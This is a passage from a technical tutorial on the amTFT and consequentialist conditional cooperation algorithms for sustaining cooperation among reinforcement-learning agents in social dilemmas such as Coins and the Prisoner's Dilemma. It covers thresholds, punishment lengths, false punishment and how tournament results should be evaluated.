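A debit is negative when the partner's action earns it less than the prescribed action would have. Some negative debits belong in the balance. If a partner gives up 0.5 to get into position and then gains 2, its net gain is 1.5, so the balance must include both amounts.

In the algorithm as printed, however, the balance W is a running sum with no lower limit. A partner that gives up reward, whether out of generosity or incompetence, builds up credit that can offset later defections. This is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental finding.

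Suppose the partner in Coins stands beside a blue coin and does not take it. The partner loses about 0.04 per turn of delay, so after 30 turns its balance has fallen by 1.2, enough to offset one theft. The agent loses about as much from the delay as the partner does, because no new coin can appear while the blue one lies there. If the partner then steals a red coin, the agent loses another 3, and the partner's balance returns to where it started.

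A selfish partner has no reason to delay on purpose so that it can steal later, since the theft only recovers the points lost by delaying. Credit is a problem when the partner has already lost points through a clumsy opening. Those points are gone whatever it does next, and it can now steal several coins without punishment. The partner can also gain credit without losing any points if a learned Q function wrongly estimates that a harmless action loses points.

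To stop the partner from saving up credit, it is better to keep the balance from falling below zero than to count every negative debit as zero. Recent losses can then still offset recent gains. If every negative debit counted as zero, random errors would no longer cancel. With a standard error of 0.2, a harmless deviation would add 0.08 on average, and a hundred of them would add 8, as much as seven thefts. Random errors will still push up a balance that cannot fall below zero, but much more slowly.

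Eccles and colleagues instead give less weight to older actions, both favours and offences. Zhou and colleagues keep the credit but use it to adjust the Reciprocator's reward. When the partner has done the Reciprocator more good than harm, the Reciprocator earns extra reward for benefiting the partner. It also subtracts its own effect on the partner from this balance of good and harm, so returning a favour or a harm cancels it.

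## Setting the threshold and the length of punishment

An amTFT agent adds each debit to the balance W and starts to punish when W passes the threshold T. The punishment factor α determines the punishment length k, because the agent must play π^D for long enough that the partner loses more than α times what it gained.

### The full algorithm

Besides its two policies, the agent keeps only two numbers: the balance W, and the number of turns of punishment left, b. Both start at 0. On every turn the agent proceeds as follows:

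1. If b = 0, it takes the action that π^C prescribes. It then observes the partner's action, estimates the debit D and adds it to W.
2. If b > 0, it takes the action that π^D prescribes and reduces b by 1. It leaves W unchanged.
3. If W is now above T, it calculates k from the new state, sets b to k and resets W to 0.

The agent computes a debit by comparing two futures in which both players cooperate, so it doesn't update W while it punishes. If it did, W would grow again even if the partner were only defending itself against π^D.

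To calculate k, the agent needs to know how much a punishment costs the partner. Write π[k] for the policy that follows π^D for k turns and π^C afterwards. If the punishment starts in state s, the partner loses

L_k(s) = V₂(s, π^C, π^C) − V₂(s, π[k], π[k])

The agent chooses the smallest k for which L_k(s) > αW. It can estimate the loss with rollouts, as it does the debit. It simulates one batch of games with cooperation throughout and another with k turns of mutual defection first, and increases k until the estimated loss exceeds αW.

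Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper contains two errors that can mislead anyone who implements this. The inequality for k is correct in the appendix, but its sign is reversed in the main text, which would make the partner lose less from the punishment than it had gained. The pseudocode also uses both αW and αT for the amount the partner must lose. W is the better choice because one large deviation can take the balance far past the threshold, and a punishment based on T would then be too short.

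### Why the partner should cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain conditions, a partner can do no better than cooperate with such an agent. The agent in their theorem is stricter than the one above. It judges each turn separately and punishes any positive debit, so it has no threshold and carries no balance from turn to turn. The theorem requires that:

- cooperative policies are exchangeable, so the partner's version of π^C works with the agent's;
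- the game is π^D-dominant, meaning that when the agent plays π[k], the partner's best reply is also π[k];
- from every state, a long enough punishment costs the partner more than α times the gain that set it off, where α is at least 1/δ.

The partner's best reply is then to play π^C while the agent cooperates and π^D while the agent punishes.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent runs a fixed program, so the partner faces an ordinary single-player problem whose state consists of the game's state and b. This reduction is exact only because the agent's policy is fixed, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out for games in general.

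The one-deviation principle applies to single-player problems with discounted, bounded rewards. If any change to a plan would improve it, so would changing a single action in some situation and returning to the plan immediately afterwards. Checking single changes in two kinds of situation is therefore enough to prove that the plan above is the best one.

While the agent is punishing, no change helps the partner, because π^D-dominance states exactly this.

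While the agent is cooperating, suppose the partner takes some action a instead of the one π^C prescribes, and write D for the debit. If no punishment followed, the deviation would change the partner's return by D. When D is zero or negative, the agent doesn't punish, and the partner gains nothing. When D is positive, the punishment starts one turn later, in some state s′, and costs the partner L_k(s′). A loss that starts one turn later counts for δ times its value, so the partner's net gain is

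D − δL_k(s′)

The agent chose k so that L_k(s′) is greater than αD. The net gain is therefore less than D − δαD, or D(1 − αδ). If α is at least 1/δ, this bound is zero or negative, so the deviation brings no net gain.

The minimum of 1/δ compensates for the partner receiving its gain one turn before its losses begin. The proof also relies on exact values and on a π^C that prescribes a single action in each state. If π^C chose at random between an action slightly better for the partner and one slightly worse, a cooperative partner would sometimes receive a positive debit, and this strict agent would punish it.

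### How long to punish in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9, a single defection gains the partner 2. During the punishment both players defect, so the partner gets 1 per turn instead of 3. The first turn of punishment costs it 2, the second 1.8 and the third 1.62, as valued when the punishment starts:

| Punishment length k | Loss when the punishment starts | Loss as valued at the defection | Partner's net gain from defecting |
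|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 3.42 | −1.42 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.88 | −2.88 |

With α = 1/δ, the punishment must reduce the other player's payoff by more than 2.22. Two turns are enough to do this, but one is not, so the agent correctly chooses k = 2.

A smaller α can lead the agent to choose the wrong k. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4.9 instead of 5, so that a defection gains 1.9. With α = 1, the agent would choose k = 1, because the loss of 2 is greater than 1.9. But the partner values this loss at only 1.8, so it still gains by defecting.

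The theorem's conditions also limit how impatient the partner can be. With the usual payoffs, even permanent punishment reduces the partner's payoff by only 2/(1 − δ). This loss has to exceed 2/δ, so δ must be above 1/2. Two turns of punishment deter defection if δ is above about 0.62, and three turns if it is above about 0.54.

Two turns of amTFT punishment therefore deter defection at a slightly lower δ than tit-for-tat, which needs 2/3. A single turn of amTFT punishment doesn't deter defection at any δ, even though tit-for-tat also retaliates for only one round. Tit-for-tat's partner has to accept a payoff of 0 to restore cooperation, whereas amTFT's partner can defect during the punishment and receive 1, and the agent will still cooperate afterwards.

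A partner that always defects against an agent with k = 2 gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three turns, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would average by cooperating. The agent gets 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67, which is less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Over 500 turns, the partner exploits the agent 167 times.

Longer punishments reduce this loss. For example, k could start at 2 and double each time the partner defects again. A constant defector could then exploit the agent only 8 times in 500 turns. The published algorithm doesn't do this. An agent that did would need some way to reduce k after the partner has cooperated for a while, because otherwise a few false punishments early in the game would lead to very long ones later.

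### When punishment takes longer

The same calculation gives a much larger k in Coins, because each player earns so little per turn. By the earlier figures, a cooperating partner earns 1 point about every 26 turns, and mutual defection reduces this to about zero. The partner gains 1.1 points from a theft. If the partner doesn't discount, the agent has to punish for about 29 turns to cancel this gain. With the training discount of 0.98 and α = 1/δ, it has to punish for about 44 turns.

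At that discount, all future cooperation is worth only about 1.9 points to the partner, so no punishment can make it lose as much as the 2.2 points it gains from two thefts. An agent that waited for a second theft before punishing would search for a sufficient k and never find one, so an implementation needs a maximum punishment length. In this example, a maximum of 100 turns would still deter the second theft but would not offset the gains from both.

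Rollouts must also be long enough to show the loss. Stastny and colleagues used rollouts of 20 turns to calculate the punishment length. In the example above, the partner loses less than 0.8 points over 20 turns of punishment, so every punishment would look too weak in rollouts of that length.

### When the partner has a better reply than π^D

The agent calculates the partner's loss by assuming that the partner plays π^D during the punishment. If the partner can earn more with another policy, it loses less than the agent calculates. Suppose a game has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma plus a third move, which earns the partner 2.5 per turn while the agent plays π^D. The agent calculates that two turns of punishment will reduce the partner's payoff by 3.8, but they reduce it by only 0.95. The partner still gains about 1.1 overall by defecting, and the agent would have to punish for six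 turns to deter it.

A partner can also have a better reply than π^D because the punishment will end. For example, apples in an orchard might grow back only if the players leave some on the trees. If both players always follow π^D, neither has much reason to leave an apple, since the other would take it. But if the agent will return to cooperation on the next turn, the partner does better to leave the last few apples and share the regrowth than to follow π^D.

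Lerer and Peysakhovich solve this with the extra learner described earlier, whose policy replaces π^D as the partner's predicted behaviour in L_k. The proof still holds if this policy is the best reply. If the learner has missed a better reply, the agent will still overestimate the partner's loss and punish too briefly.

### What a positive threshold gives away

The theorem does not cover an agent with a threshold T above 0. Such an agent ignores its partner's gains from deviating until they total more than T, so a partner that knows this can profit by deviating a little.

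In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, the partner's first defection raises the balance to 2 and its second raises it to 4, so the agent punishes neither. The third raises the balance to 6 and triggers punishment. A partner that defects twice and then cooperates for the rest of the game therefore keeps 4 extra points, while the agent loses 6.

The threshold also affects how long the agent must punish. The agent clears the balance each time it punishes, so the partner can then defect twice more unpunished. With k = 2, which was enough without a threshold, the partner gains 2 from a third defection and loses 3.42 from the punishment. But the two unpunished defections that follow are worth 2.77 to it at that point, so it ends up 1.35 ahead.

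The algorithm avoids this by basing k on the whole balance. With W = 6 and α = 1/δ, the punishment must reduce the partner's reward by more than 6.67, so the agent chooses k = 4. A third defection no longer benefits the partner, so its best plan is to defect twice and stop.

Even so, four turns of punishment don't quite cancel the gains from three defections in a row. Discounted to the first defection, the gains are worth 5.42 and the punishment takes away 5.01. The agent sums the debits without adjusting the earlier ones for the time that has passed, so an agent with a positive threshold needs an α somewhat above 1/δ. In this example α = 1.25 is enough, and gives k = 5.

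T limits how much the partner can gain without punishment, but the agent can lose much more. In Coins with T = 6, the partner can steal five coins before the agent reacts to the sixth. The agent loses about 3 points per theft, or about 15 for the five, while it would earn only about 19 from a 500-turn game of mutual cooperation. Punishment would then have to last about 170 turns to cancel the partner's gains from all six thefts, even if the partner doesn't discount future rewards.

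### False punishment

The agent needs a positive threshold because its estimates contain errors. If it punished every positive debit, it would punish about half of all harmless deviations, since a random error is as likely to be positive as negative.

Suppose the partner cooperates for 500 turns, and the debit on each turn has an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum of the errors then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √500, or 4.47, so the probability that it ends above 2 is about 33%. The balance may also have passed 2 earlier and come back down. A balance that has just reached 2 is equally likely to end above or below it, so the probability of reaching 2 at some point is about twice as high, or 65%. The probability of at least one false punishment is therefore about 65% with T = 2 and 18% with T = 6.

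The same method shows how the risk depends on the quality of the estimates:

| Errors in the debit | False punishment with T = 2 | False punishment with T = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.2 on 500 turns | 65% | 18% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 on 250 turns | 53% | 6% |
| Standard deviation 0.1 on 500 turns | 37% | Under 1% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 on 500 turns, balance never below 0 | Over 99% | About a third |

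The second row is closer to how the agent would work with rollouts, because the debit is exactly 0 whenever the partner takes the prescribed action. The last row shows that a designer who stops the partner from saving up credit also needs either a higher threshold or better estimates.

Improving the estimates is usually better than raising the threshold. Halving the error takes four times as many simulated games, but it reduces the risk at T = 6 from 18% to under 1% without allowing the partner any more unpunished defection. To get the same reduction by raising the threshold, the designer would have to double it to 12, and a partner in Coins could then steal ten coins without punishment.

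Stastny and colleagues had this problem too, but solved it differently. Long rollouts made their debits so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They stopped using rollouts for the debit and compared only the immediate rewards from the actual and the prescribed action. This works in Coins, where a theft is rewarded immediately. It would fail in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where a winning stroke brings no reward when the player makes it. By the time the point is scored, the partner's current action no longer affects the reward, so the debit is 0 then too.

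Bias is harder to deal with than random error because its total grows in proportion to the number of turns, while total random error grows with the square root. With the bias of 0.02 points per move from the earlier example, the balance passes a threshold of 2 every 100 turns and a threshold of 6 every 300, even if the partner never defects. A bias in the other direction gives the partner 2 points of credit every 100 turns, enough to cover one theft and most of a second.

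Raising the threshold only delays the effect of a bias. A better approach is to have cooperative policies from several training runs play each other, average their debits, and subtract that average as an estimate of the bias. Using several runs matters because a network's errors depend on a player's habits, so a correction based on one style of play may not suit another.

A false punishment can do more damage if the partner is also an amTFT agent. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma punish any gain for two turns, and the first player starts a punishment by mistake:

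| Turn | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects in retaliation |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects in retaliation | Cooperates |

Turn 4 repeats turn 1, so the pattern continues until another mistake breaks it. Each player averages 2 instead of 3. Tit-for-tat players have the same weakness but lose less, averaging 2.5 while they alternate. A positive threshold makes the first mistake less likely, but it may not end the pattern. With T = 5, a four-turn punishment earns the punisher enough at a cooperator's expense to pass the other player's threshold too.

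### Choosing the settings

Published experiments give little guidance on values. Lerer and Peysakhovich don't report the threshold, the punishment factor, or the number B and length M of the rollouts. The appendix to Stastny and colleagues gives a discount factor of 0.96 and the 20-turn rollouts for punishment length, but T and α are only in the parameter files that accompany the code. Copying their values would be of limited use anyway, because T is an amount of reward. A game with rewards ten times as large needs a threshold ten times as high.

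A designer can instead set T from the agent's errors. To measure these, the designer pairs the agent's π^C with cooperative policies from other training runs and records how high the balance rises in each game. A reasonable candidate for T is the lowest threshold that the balance passes in no more than, say, 5% of these games. The designer should then work out how much a partner could take without pushing the balance past T. If that is too much, the estimates need to improve before the agent is ready to play.

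Stastny and colleagues chose their settings by how much welfare the agents achieved in self-play. This criterion alone would be misleading for the threshold. It favours the highest value available, because copies of a cooperative agent never defect and punishing them can only reduce total welfare. A test against a selfish partner shows how much the agent loses by being lenient.

α must be at least 1/δ, and a larger value provides a margin for error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9, setting α = 2 makes the agent punish for k = 3 turns instead of 2. Unlike two turns, three are enough to deter a partner that is less patient than the agent assumes, with a δ of 0.6, or one whose defections the agent detects only half the time. But false punishments also last longer.

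In most cases the designer sets T and α and lets the agent calculate k, but a fixed k is simpler and needs no rollouts during play. The table lists it separately for that reason:

| Parameter | Effect of raising it | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold T | Fewer false punishments, but more unpunished deviation | The agent punishes cooperative policies from other training runs | A selfish partner keeps deviating and the agent seldom responds |
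| Punishment factor α | Longer punishments and a larger margin for error | A learner trained against the agent earns more by deviating and accepting the punishment | One false punishment takes up much of the game, or no k is long enough |
| Punishment length k, if fixed | Stronger deterrence, but slower return to cooperation | A constant defector earns as much as a cooperator | The players seldom return to cooperation before the game ends |
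| Number of rollouts B | Smaller random errors, but more computation | Debits for the same move vary widely when the agent estimates them again | The agent is slow, and extra rollouts hardly change the debits |
| Rollout length M | The agent sees later consequences, but with more random variation | Harmful moves with delayed rewards get debits near 0 | Harmless moves get large debits of either sign |

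## Testing whether the agent sustains cooperation

After choosing T and α, the designer still needs to test how the agent behaves with different kinds of partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this by running a tournament and summarised each strategy in three numbers.

### Three measures

Write S₁(X, Y) for the average total reward of player 1 when it uses strategy X and player 2 uses strategy Y, and S₂(X, Y) for the reward of player 2. C stands for a player that always follows π^C, and D for one that always follows π^D. The measures are

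SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is what the strategy earns when its partner uses the same strategy. Safety is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector would earn against that same opponent, so a negative value is a loss from being exploited. IncentC is how much more the partner earns by cooperating than by defecting. If it is negative, a selfish partner who can only cooperate or defect will defect.

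An agent can easily score well on SelfMatch or Safety alone. Unconditional cooperators have a good SelfMatch because they do very well with one another, and a pure defector has a good Safety, which is exactly 0 by definition.

Each measure also has a limitation. SelfMatch can be high because copies of an agent share habits that an unfamiliar partner may lack. Safety depends on how well D plays, so an incompetent π^D makes every strategy look safe. It also depends on the game's length, because a constant defector gets a new chance to exploit amTFT after every punishment. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example with k = 2, Safety would be −167 after 500 turns and about twice that after 1,000.

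IncentC compares only two kinds of partner, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. In the same game with T = 5, consider an agent that punishes every third defection for four turns. Over 500 turns, the constant cooperator earns 1,500 and the constant defector 1,364, so IncentC is 136, which suggests that partners do better by cooperating. But a partner that defects twice and then cooperates for the rest of the game earns 1,504, more than either.

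### The Coins tournament

Lerer and Peysakhovich played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. Training games had random lengths, but the tournament games had a fixed length to make payoffs easier to compare. This gave the players no reason to defect near the end, since their policies had no way of counting turns. The scores in Coins were:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
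| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defection | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The payoffs behind these scores show how:

| Agent's strategy | Cooperating partner earns | Defecting partner earns | Agent earns against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | 109 | −56 |
| Pure defection | −56 | 2 | 2 |
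| amTFT | 65 | 32 | −14 |

A partner facing amTFT earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. A defecting partner still earned much more, at the agent's expense, than the 2 points it would have earned against another defector.

The payoffs also give a rough count of the thefts. With each theft, the thief gains 1 point and the owner loses 3, so the gap between their payoffs changes by 4. The gap was 165 points between a defector and a pure cooperator, and 46 between a defector and amTFT. The defector therefore took about 41 coins from the cooperator, and about 11 or 12 more from amTFT than amTFT took back.

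These figures also show false punishment. A cooperator earned 68 with another cooperator but 65 with amTFT. The cooperative policies were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from punishment. It equals about one wrongly taken coin per game, although a few games with long punishments could produce the same average. Two amTFT agents lost more, with a joint total of 126 instead of 136. Each wrongly taken coin lowers the total by 2, so they took about five per game. This fits the earlier point that a false punishment can provoke retaliation from another amTFT agent.

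These totals are hard to compare with results from other versions of Coins. At the rates worked out earlier, a cooperator would need more than 1,700 turns to earn 68 points, so the tournament games were probably much longer than the average training game. In the version that Eccles and colleagues built, two perfect cooperators could expect only about 50 points between them over 500 turns. A fairer comparison is the share of the gain from cooperation that agents keep. In the tournament, mutual cooperation earned each player 66 points more than mutual defection, and two amTFT agents kept 61 of those, or 92%.

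### Why Grim Trigger behaved like a defector

The tournament also included the Grim Trigger agent described earlier, which judges its partner by actions and defects permanently after a single mismatch, however harmless. If a cooperative partner takes the expected action on 95% of turns, Grim Trigger starts defecting after 20 turns on average, so it defects for most of a game that lasts several hundred turns.

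The payoffs in an earlier draft of the paper support this. Two Grim Trigger agents earned 2 each, and a cooperator facing one earned −56, the same as against a pure defector. Grim Trigger's SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC were therefore 2, 0 and −58, identical to those of pure defection. The comparison supports judging a partner by the value of its actions, but Grim Trigger was a weak baseline, since almost any tolerance for harmless deviations would have improved it.

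That draft also includes a stronger competitor, a Grim Trigger that did not treat every deviation as defection. Its payoffs give a SelfMatch of 48, a Safety of −3 and an IncentC of 37, so it was safer than amTFT and gave partners a slightly larger incentive to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich nevertheless judged it worse because a cooperator earned 45 against it and 66 against amTFT.

IncentC is the difference between what a cooperator and a defector earn against the agent. An agent can therefore score well even if cooperators earn little against it, as long as defectors earn even less. So a test should also compare what a cooperator earns against the agent with what it earns against another cooperator.

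### Conflicting scores in Pong

The results for the Pong Player's Dilemma are less clear because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The summary of the results lists a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5 for amTFT, but the full payoffs in the appendix imply about −4 and 0. The captions of the appendix tables for Coins and Pong are also swapped.

The difference matters most for IncentC. A partner does better by cooperating when IncentC is 2.5, but does equally well by defecting when it is 0, which means amTFT has failed to give the partner a reason to cooperate.

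A second tournament helps a little. The same two researchers used the same trained Pong policies when they compared amTFT with a scheme that monitors only the agent's own rewards, and obtained these scores:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pure defection | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The Safety of −5.2 is closer to the result in the first paper's appendix, while the IncentC of 2.6 is closer to the one in its summary. Most plausibly, amTFT gives its partner some incentive to cooperate in Pong, but a defector lowers its payoff more than the summary suggests. The support for this reading is weak because the two tournaments may have used games of different lengths.

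Relative to pure cooperation, amTFT lost about 28% to a defector in both Pong and Coins. Each point scored in Pong lowers the joint total by 1. Two defectors scored about 12 points per game between them, two amTFT agents about 3, and two pure cooperators none. When paired with each other, amTFT agents kept only 73% of the gain from cooperation in Pong, compared with 92% in Coins. The likely cause is false punishment, since debits are harder to estimate in Pong.

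### amTFT as a teacher

The tournament partners had finished learning before they met the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested whether a partner that is still learning would discover that cooperating is in its interest. They fixed the strategy of one player, the Teacher, and trained a new selfish agent, the Learner, against it in Coins. They repeated the training 20 times.

With a purely cooperative Teacher, the Learner learned to take every coin. With a purely defecting Teacher, it also learned to take coins of both colours, but much more slowly, because the Teacher reached most coins first. With an amTFT Teacher, the Learner learned to collect only its own coins. Both players earned more than when the Teacher always defected, so a selfish designer would also have reason to choose amTFT.

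This is stronger evidence than IncentC, because the Learner could try any policy that depends on the current board. But the Learner had no memory, and the board does not show how many coins it has already stolen, so it could not learn to steal until the balance was just below the threshold and then stop. The experiment shows that cooperating beat the other simple policies the Learner tried. A partner with a memory might still find a way to exploit the agent.

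The cooperation an agent teaches others may also last only while that agent is present. Eccles and colleagues trained selfish agents alongside reciprocating ones, and the selfish agents learned to cooperate more. When training continued without the reciprocators, the selfish agents went back to free-riding.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the teaching experiment in Pong but could not make it work. The punishment comes long after the stroke that triggered it, so a learner has to be patient to connect the two. With δ = 0.99, a loss 200 frames away counts for only 13% of its value. Their learning algorithm became unstable when they made the Learner patient enough. The failure does not show whether amTFT rewards cooperation in Pong, but it means that a good incentive may have no effect if the partner's algorithm cannot learn from it.

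### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the full tournament independently. Stastny and colleagues came closest, by rebuilding amTFT for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. They measured success on a scale that can be compared across games:

score = (welfare achieved − welfare when cooperation fails) / (best possible welfare − welfare when cooperation fails)

If the researchers use several welfare functions, they calculate this score for each and take the highest. A score of 1 means the players did as well as possible by at least one of these standards. The cooperation they found between separately trained agents supports the SelfMatch result, but the score cannot confirm the Safety or IncentC of the original agent. Their version also differed from the original in how it estimated debits and punished. Agents trained on different objectives did much worse together in other games.

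*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) reports a more worrying result. It extends the approach to a game with four agents, each collecting coins in its own room. An agent receives 2 whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, and loses 1 when it collects a coin of another colour. Cooperation therefore means losing 1 so that another agent gains 2. In one version, the agents form two separate pairs whose members can help each other, much like two games with two players.

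The researchers used close relatives of the three measures, with the total reward of all players in place of SelfMatch. They tested the agent once with correct information about how much the others were cooperating, and once when it had to work this out for itself. The scores are per turn, multiplied by 100:

| Information about the others' cooperation | Total reward | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
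|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the agent | 62.8 | −0.4 | 14.5 |
| Detected by the agent | 59.9 | −13.2 | −7.7 |

With its own detector, the agent was almost as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator, whose Safety was −15.2, and its partner did better by defecting. The total reward hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at that would have missed the failure.

These figures come from only three runs of 500 turns, and the agent was not amTFT. It adjusted its cooperation by degrees and estimated how much others cooperated from ratios of small differences between learned values, which magnify errors in those values. The result may not carry over to amTFT, but it does show that a sound rule for responding to defection offers little protection if the agent cannot recognise defection. The designer therefore has to test the rule together with the agent's ability to recognise defection.

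### Testing an agent in a new environment

The designer should fix every part of the agent before testing it, including the method of estimating debits, and then play it against several kinds of partner:

| Partner | What to record | Sign of trouble | In the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policies from separate training runs | The partner's payoff, compared with what it earns with another cooperator | The partner earns clearly less with the agent | Partly: cooperators took part, but the description does not specify separate runs |
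| The same cooperative policies | How often the agent punishes them, and for how many turns | More false punishment than the designer accepted when setting T | No count reported |
| Defecting policies from separate training runs | The agent's loss per turn, and the number of turns before it first punishes | The loss is close to that of a pure cooperator | Yes for the total loss |
| A learner with a memory, trained to exploit the agent | The learner's payoff, compared with a cooperator's | The learner earns more than a cooperator | Partly: a learner without a memory, in Coins only |

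The cooperative partners should not include any that the designer used to set the threshold T. Otherwise, the test only confirms that T suits the partners used to set it.

The designer also needs enough games to measure a low rate of false punishment. An agent that falsely punishes in 5% of games has about a 5% chance of playing 60 games without a false punishment, so seeing none in 60 games does little to rule out rates below 5%. Varying the partners matters as much as the number of games, because a learned Q function may happen to be accurate for one partner's style.

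The designer should let the exploiting learner see the agent's balance W and the number of punishment turns left, b. Real partners will seldom have this information, but it makes the agent's weaknesses easier to find. As in the earlier test of π^D, the learner should start from a trained policy, π^C in some training runs and π^D in others. The games should end at random times, so that the learner does not just learn to defect on the last turn.

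Even then, a learner may find no exploit because it searched badly. To check for this, we can compare it with a hand-written partner that deviates whenever this is profitable and would keep the balance below T, and otherwise cooperates. In the earlier Coins example with T = 6, this partner would steal five coins and gain about 5.5 points. If the trained learner earns less than this partner, it has missed a known exploit, and its failure to find others is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

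## Monitoring one's own rewards when the partner's actions are hidden

An amTFT agent needs to see its partner's actions to estimate a debit, but those actions are often hidden. A fishing crew, for example, knows its own catch but not what the crew on the far shore is doing. For these cases, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), in which the agent monitors only its own rewards. It cooperates while they stay close to what it would earn with a cooperative partner, and defects when they fall too far below that level.

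### The reference level

The designer trains π^C and π^D by self-play, as for amTFT. Write ρ(C, C) for the agent's average reward per turn when both players follow π^C, ρ(C, D) for its average when it cooperates and the partner defects, and ρ(D, D) for its average under mutual defection. The agent plays π^C while its average reward so far is above the reference level

(1 − λ) × ρ(C, C) + λ × ρ(C, D)

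and plays π^D otherwise. The leniency λ, which the original paper calls α, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent would demand the full cooperative rate, and at 1 it would tolerate constant exploitation.

Suppose the agent averages 2 per turn under mutual cooperation and 1 when exploited. With λ = 0.2, the reference level is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If the partner cooperates for 100 turns and then starts to defect, the agent's average falls to 1.8 after 25 turns of defection, and the agent switches to π^D. The agent returns to π^C as soon as its average is above 1.8 again, so it doesn't need to calculate a punishment length.

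### Two long-run guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that:

1. if the partner always follows π^C, both players' average rewards converge to their rates under mutual cooperation;
2. if the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average below the reference level, the partner averages no more than it would under mutual defection.

Both results assume that the long-run reward rate for any pair of policies does not depend on the starting state. This assumption fails in a lake whose fish can die out. After early overfishing, even two cooperators catch nothing, and a CCC agent would treat a partner that now cooperates as a defector for the rest of the game. The proof also requires (π^D, π^D) to be an equilibrium that gives both players less reward than cooperation does. It further requires that an agent that sometimes plays π^D against a cooperator get at least as much reward as it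 would by always cooperating.

For the first guarantee, suppose that the partner always cooperates. In the example, the agent then averages at least 2 per turn however it divides its time between π^C and π^D. This is more than the 1.8 per turn it needs, so its lead eventually exceeds any fixed amount. Because rewards are bounded, a short run of bad luck can reduce the lead only by a limited amount, and over a long run the average is almost certain to stay above 1.8. Once the lead is large enough, the agent will very probably never fall below the reference level again, and so will play π^C from then on.

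The second guarantee has a shorter proof. If the agent's average settles below the reference level, then from some turn onwards the agent always plays π^D. Since (π^D, π^D) is an equilibrium, the partner can't average more than ρ(D, D) against π^D.

Neither guarantee covers a partner that defects just rarely enough. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ρ(C, C) is 3 and ρ(C, D) is 0, so λ = 0.2 gives a reference level of 2.4. A partner that defects slightly less often than every fifth turn keeps the agent's average above 2.4 forever and earns almost 3.4 per turn. With λ = 0.05, the partner can defect only about once in 20 turns, which raises its own average to 3.1. CCC also doesn't protect against a partner that wants to destroy the agent's reward and is willing to accept a lower reward itself.

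### Coasting on past cooperation

A CCC agent reacts more slowly to defection the longer its partner has cooperated. In the first example, a partner that had cooperated for 100 turns could defect for 25 turns before the agent responded, and one that had cooperated for 1,000 turns could defect for 250.

Economists studied this problem earlier. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain, so that a firm with poor results cannot be sure that another firm cheated. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses an employer who sees whether a worker succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer counts successes over a review period and imposes a penalty phase if the total falls short of a quota that includes a margin for bad luck. A new review then begins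 with a clean record.

Radner noted that a worker who meets the quota early can slack off until the review ends, and that one too far behind to meet it also has no reason to try. But starting each review with a clean record limits how much credit a worker can save up. A CCC agent could similarly restart its average every few hundred turns, though it would then have less evidence to tell defection from bad luck.

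Radner's margin grows more slowly than the review period but faster than its square root. For example, a margin of R^0.75 successes in a review of R periods is 32 when R is 100 and 1,000 when R is 10,000, so it shrinks from 32% to 10% of the periods. Random variation grows only with the square root, so an honest worker is less likely to fail a longer review. By contrast, CCC's λ allows the partner the same share of defection however long the game lasts.

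### Returning to cooperation

A partner that has defected can speed up reconciliation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". Suppose that after 100 turns the agent has 170 points, 10 fewer than the reference level requires. If the partner now cooperates and the agent earns 2 points per turn, the shortfall shrinks by 0.2 per turn and the agent needs about 50 turns to recover. If the partner gives the agent 1 more point per turn, the agent needs only 9 turns. In Coins, the partner could do this by standing aside and letting the agent collect coins of both colours.

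Unlike amTFT, which returns to cooperation after a set number of turns whatever the partner does, a CCC agent never resumes cooperating with a constant defector merely because time has passed. But for the same reason, two CCC agents can get stuck in mutual defection. If bad luck pushes both agents' rewards below their reference levels, both defect, and mutual defection normally yields too little reward for either to recover. The first guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies only when the partner always cooperates.

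### Reference levels for a finite game

In a game of limited length, a cooperative partner may leave the agent below its long-run rate for three reasons: the partner's version of π^C differs from the agent's, the starting position was unfavourable, or the rewards were unlucky. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore compute a separate reference level for each turn, in total rather than average reward:

1. The agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another in which it cooperates and its partner defects. The researchers used 32 games of each kind.
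2. For each turn, it records its own total reward so far in every simulated game.
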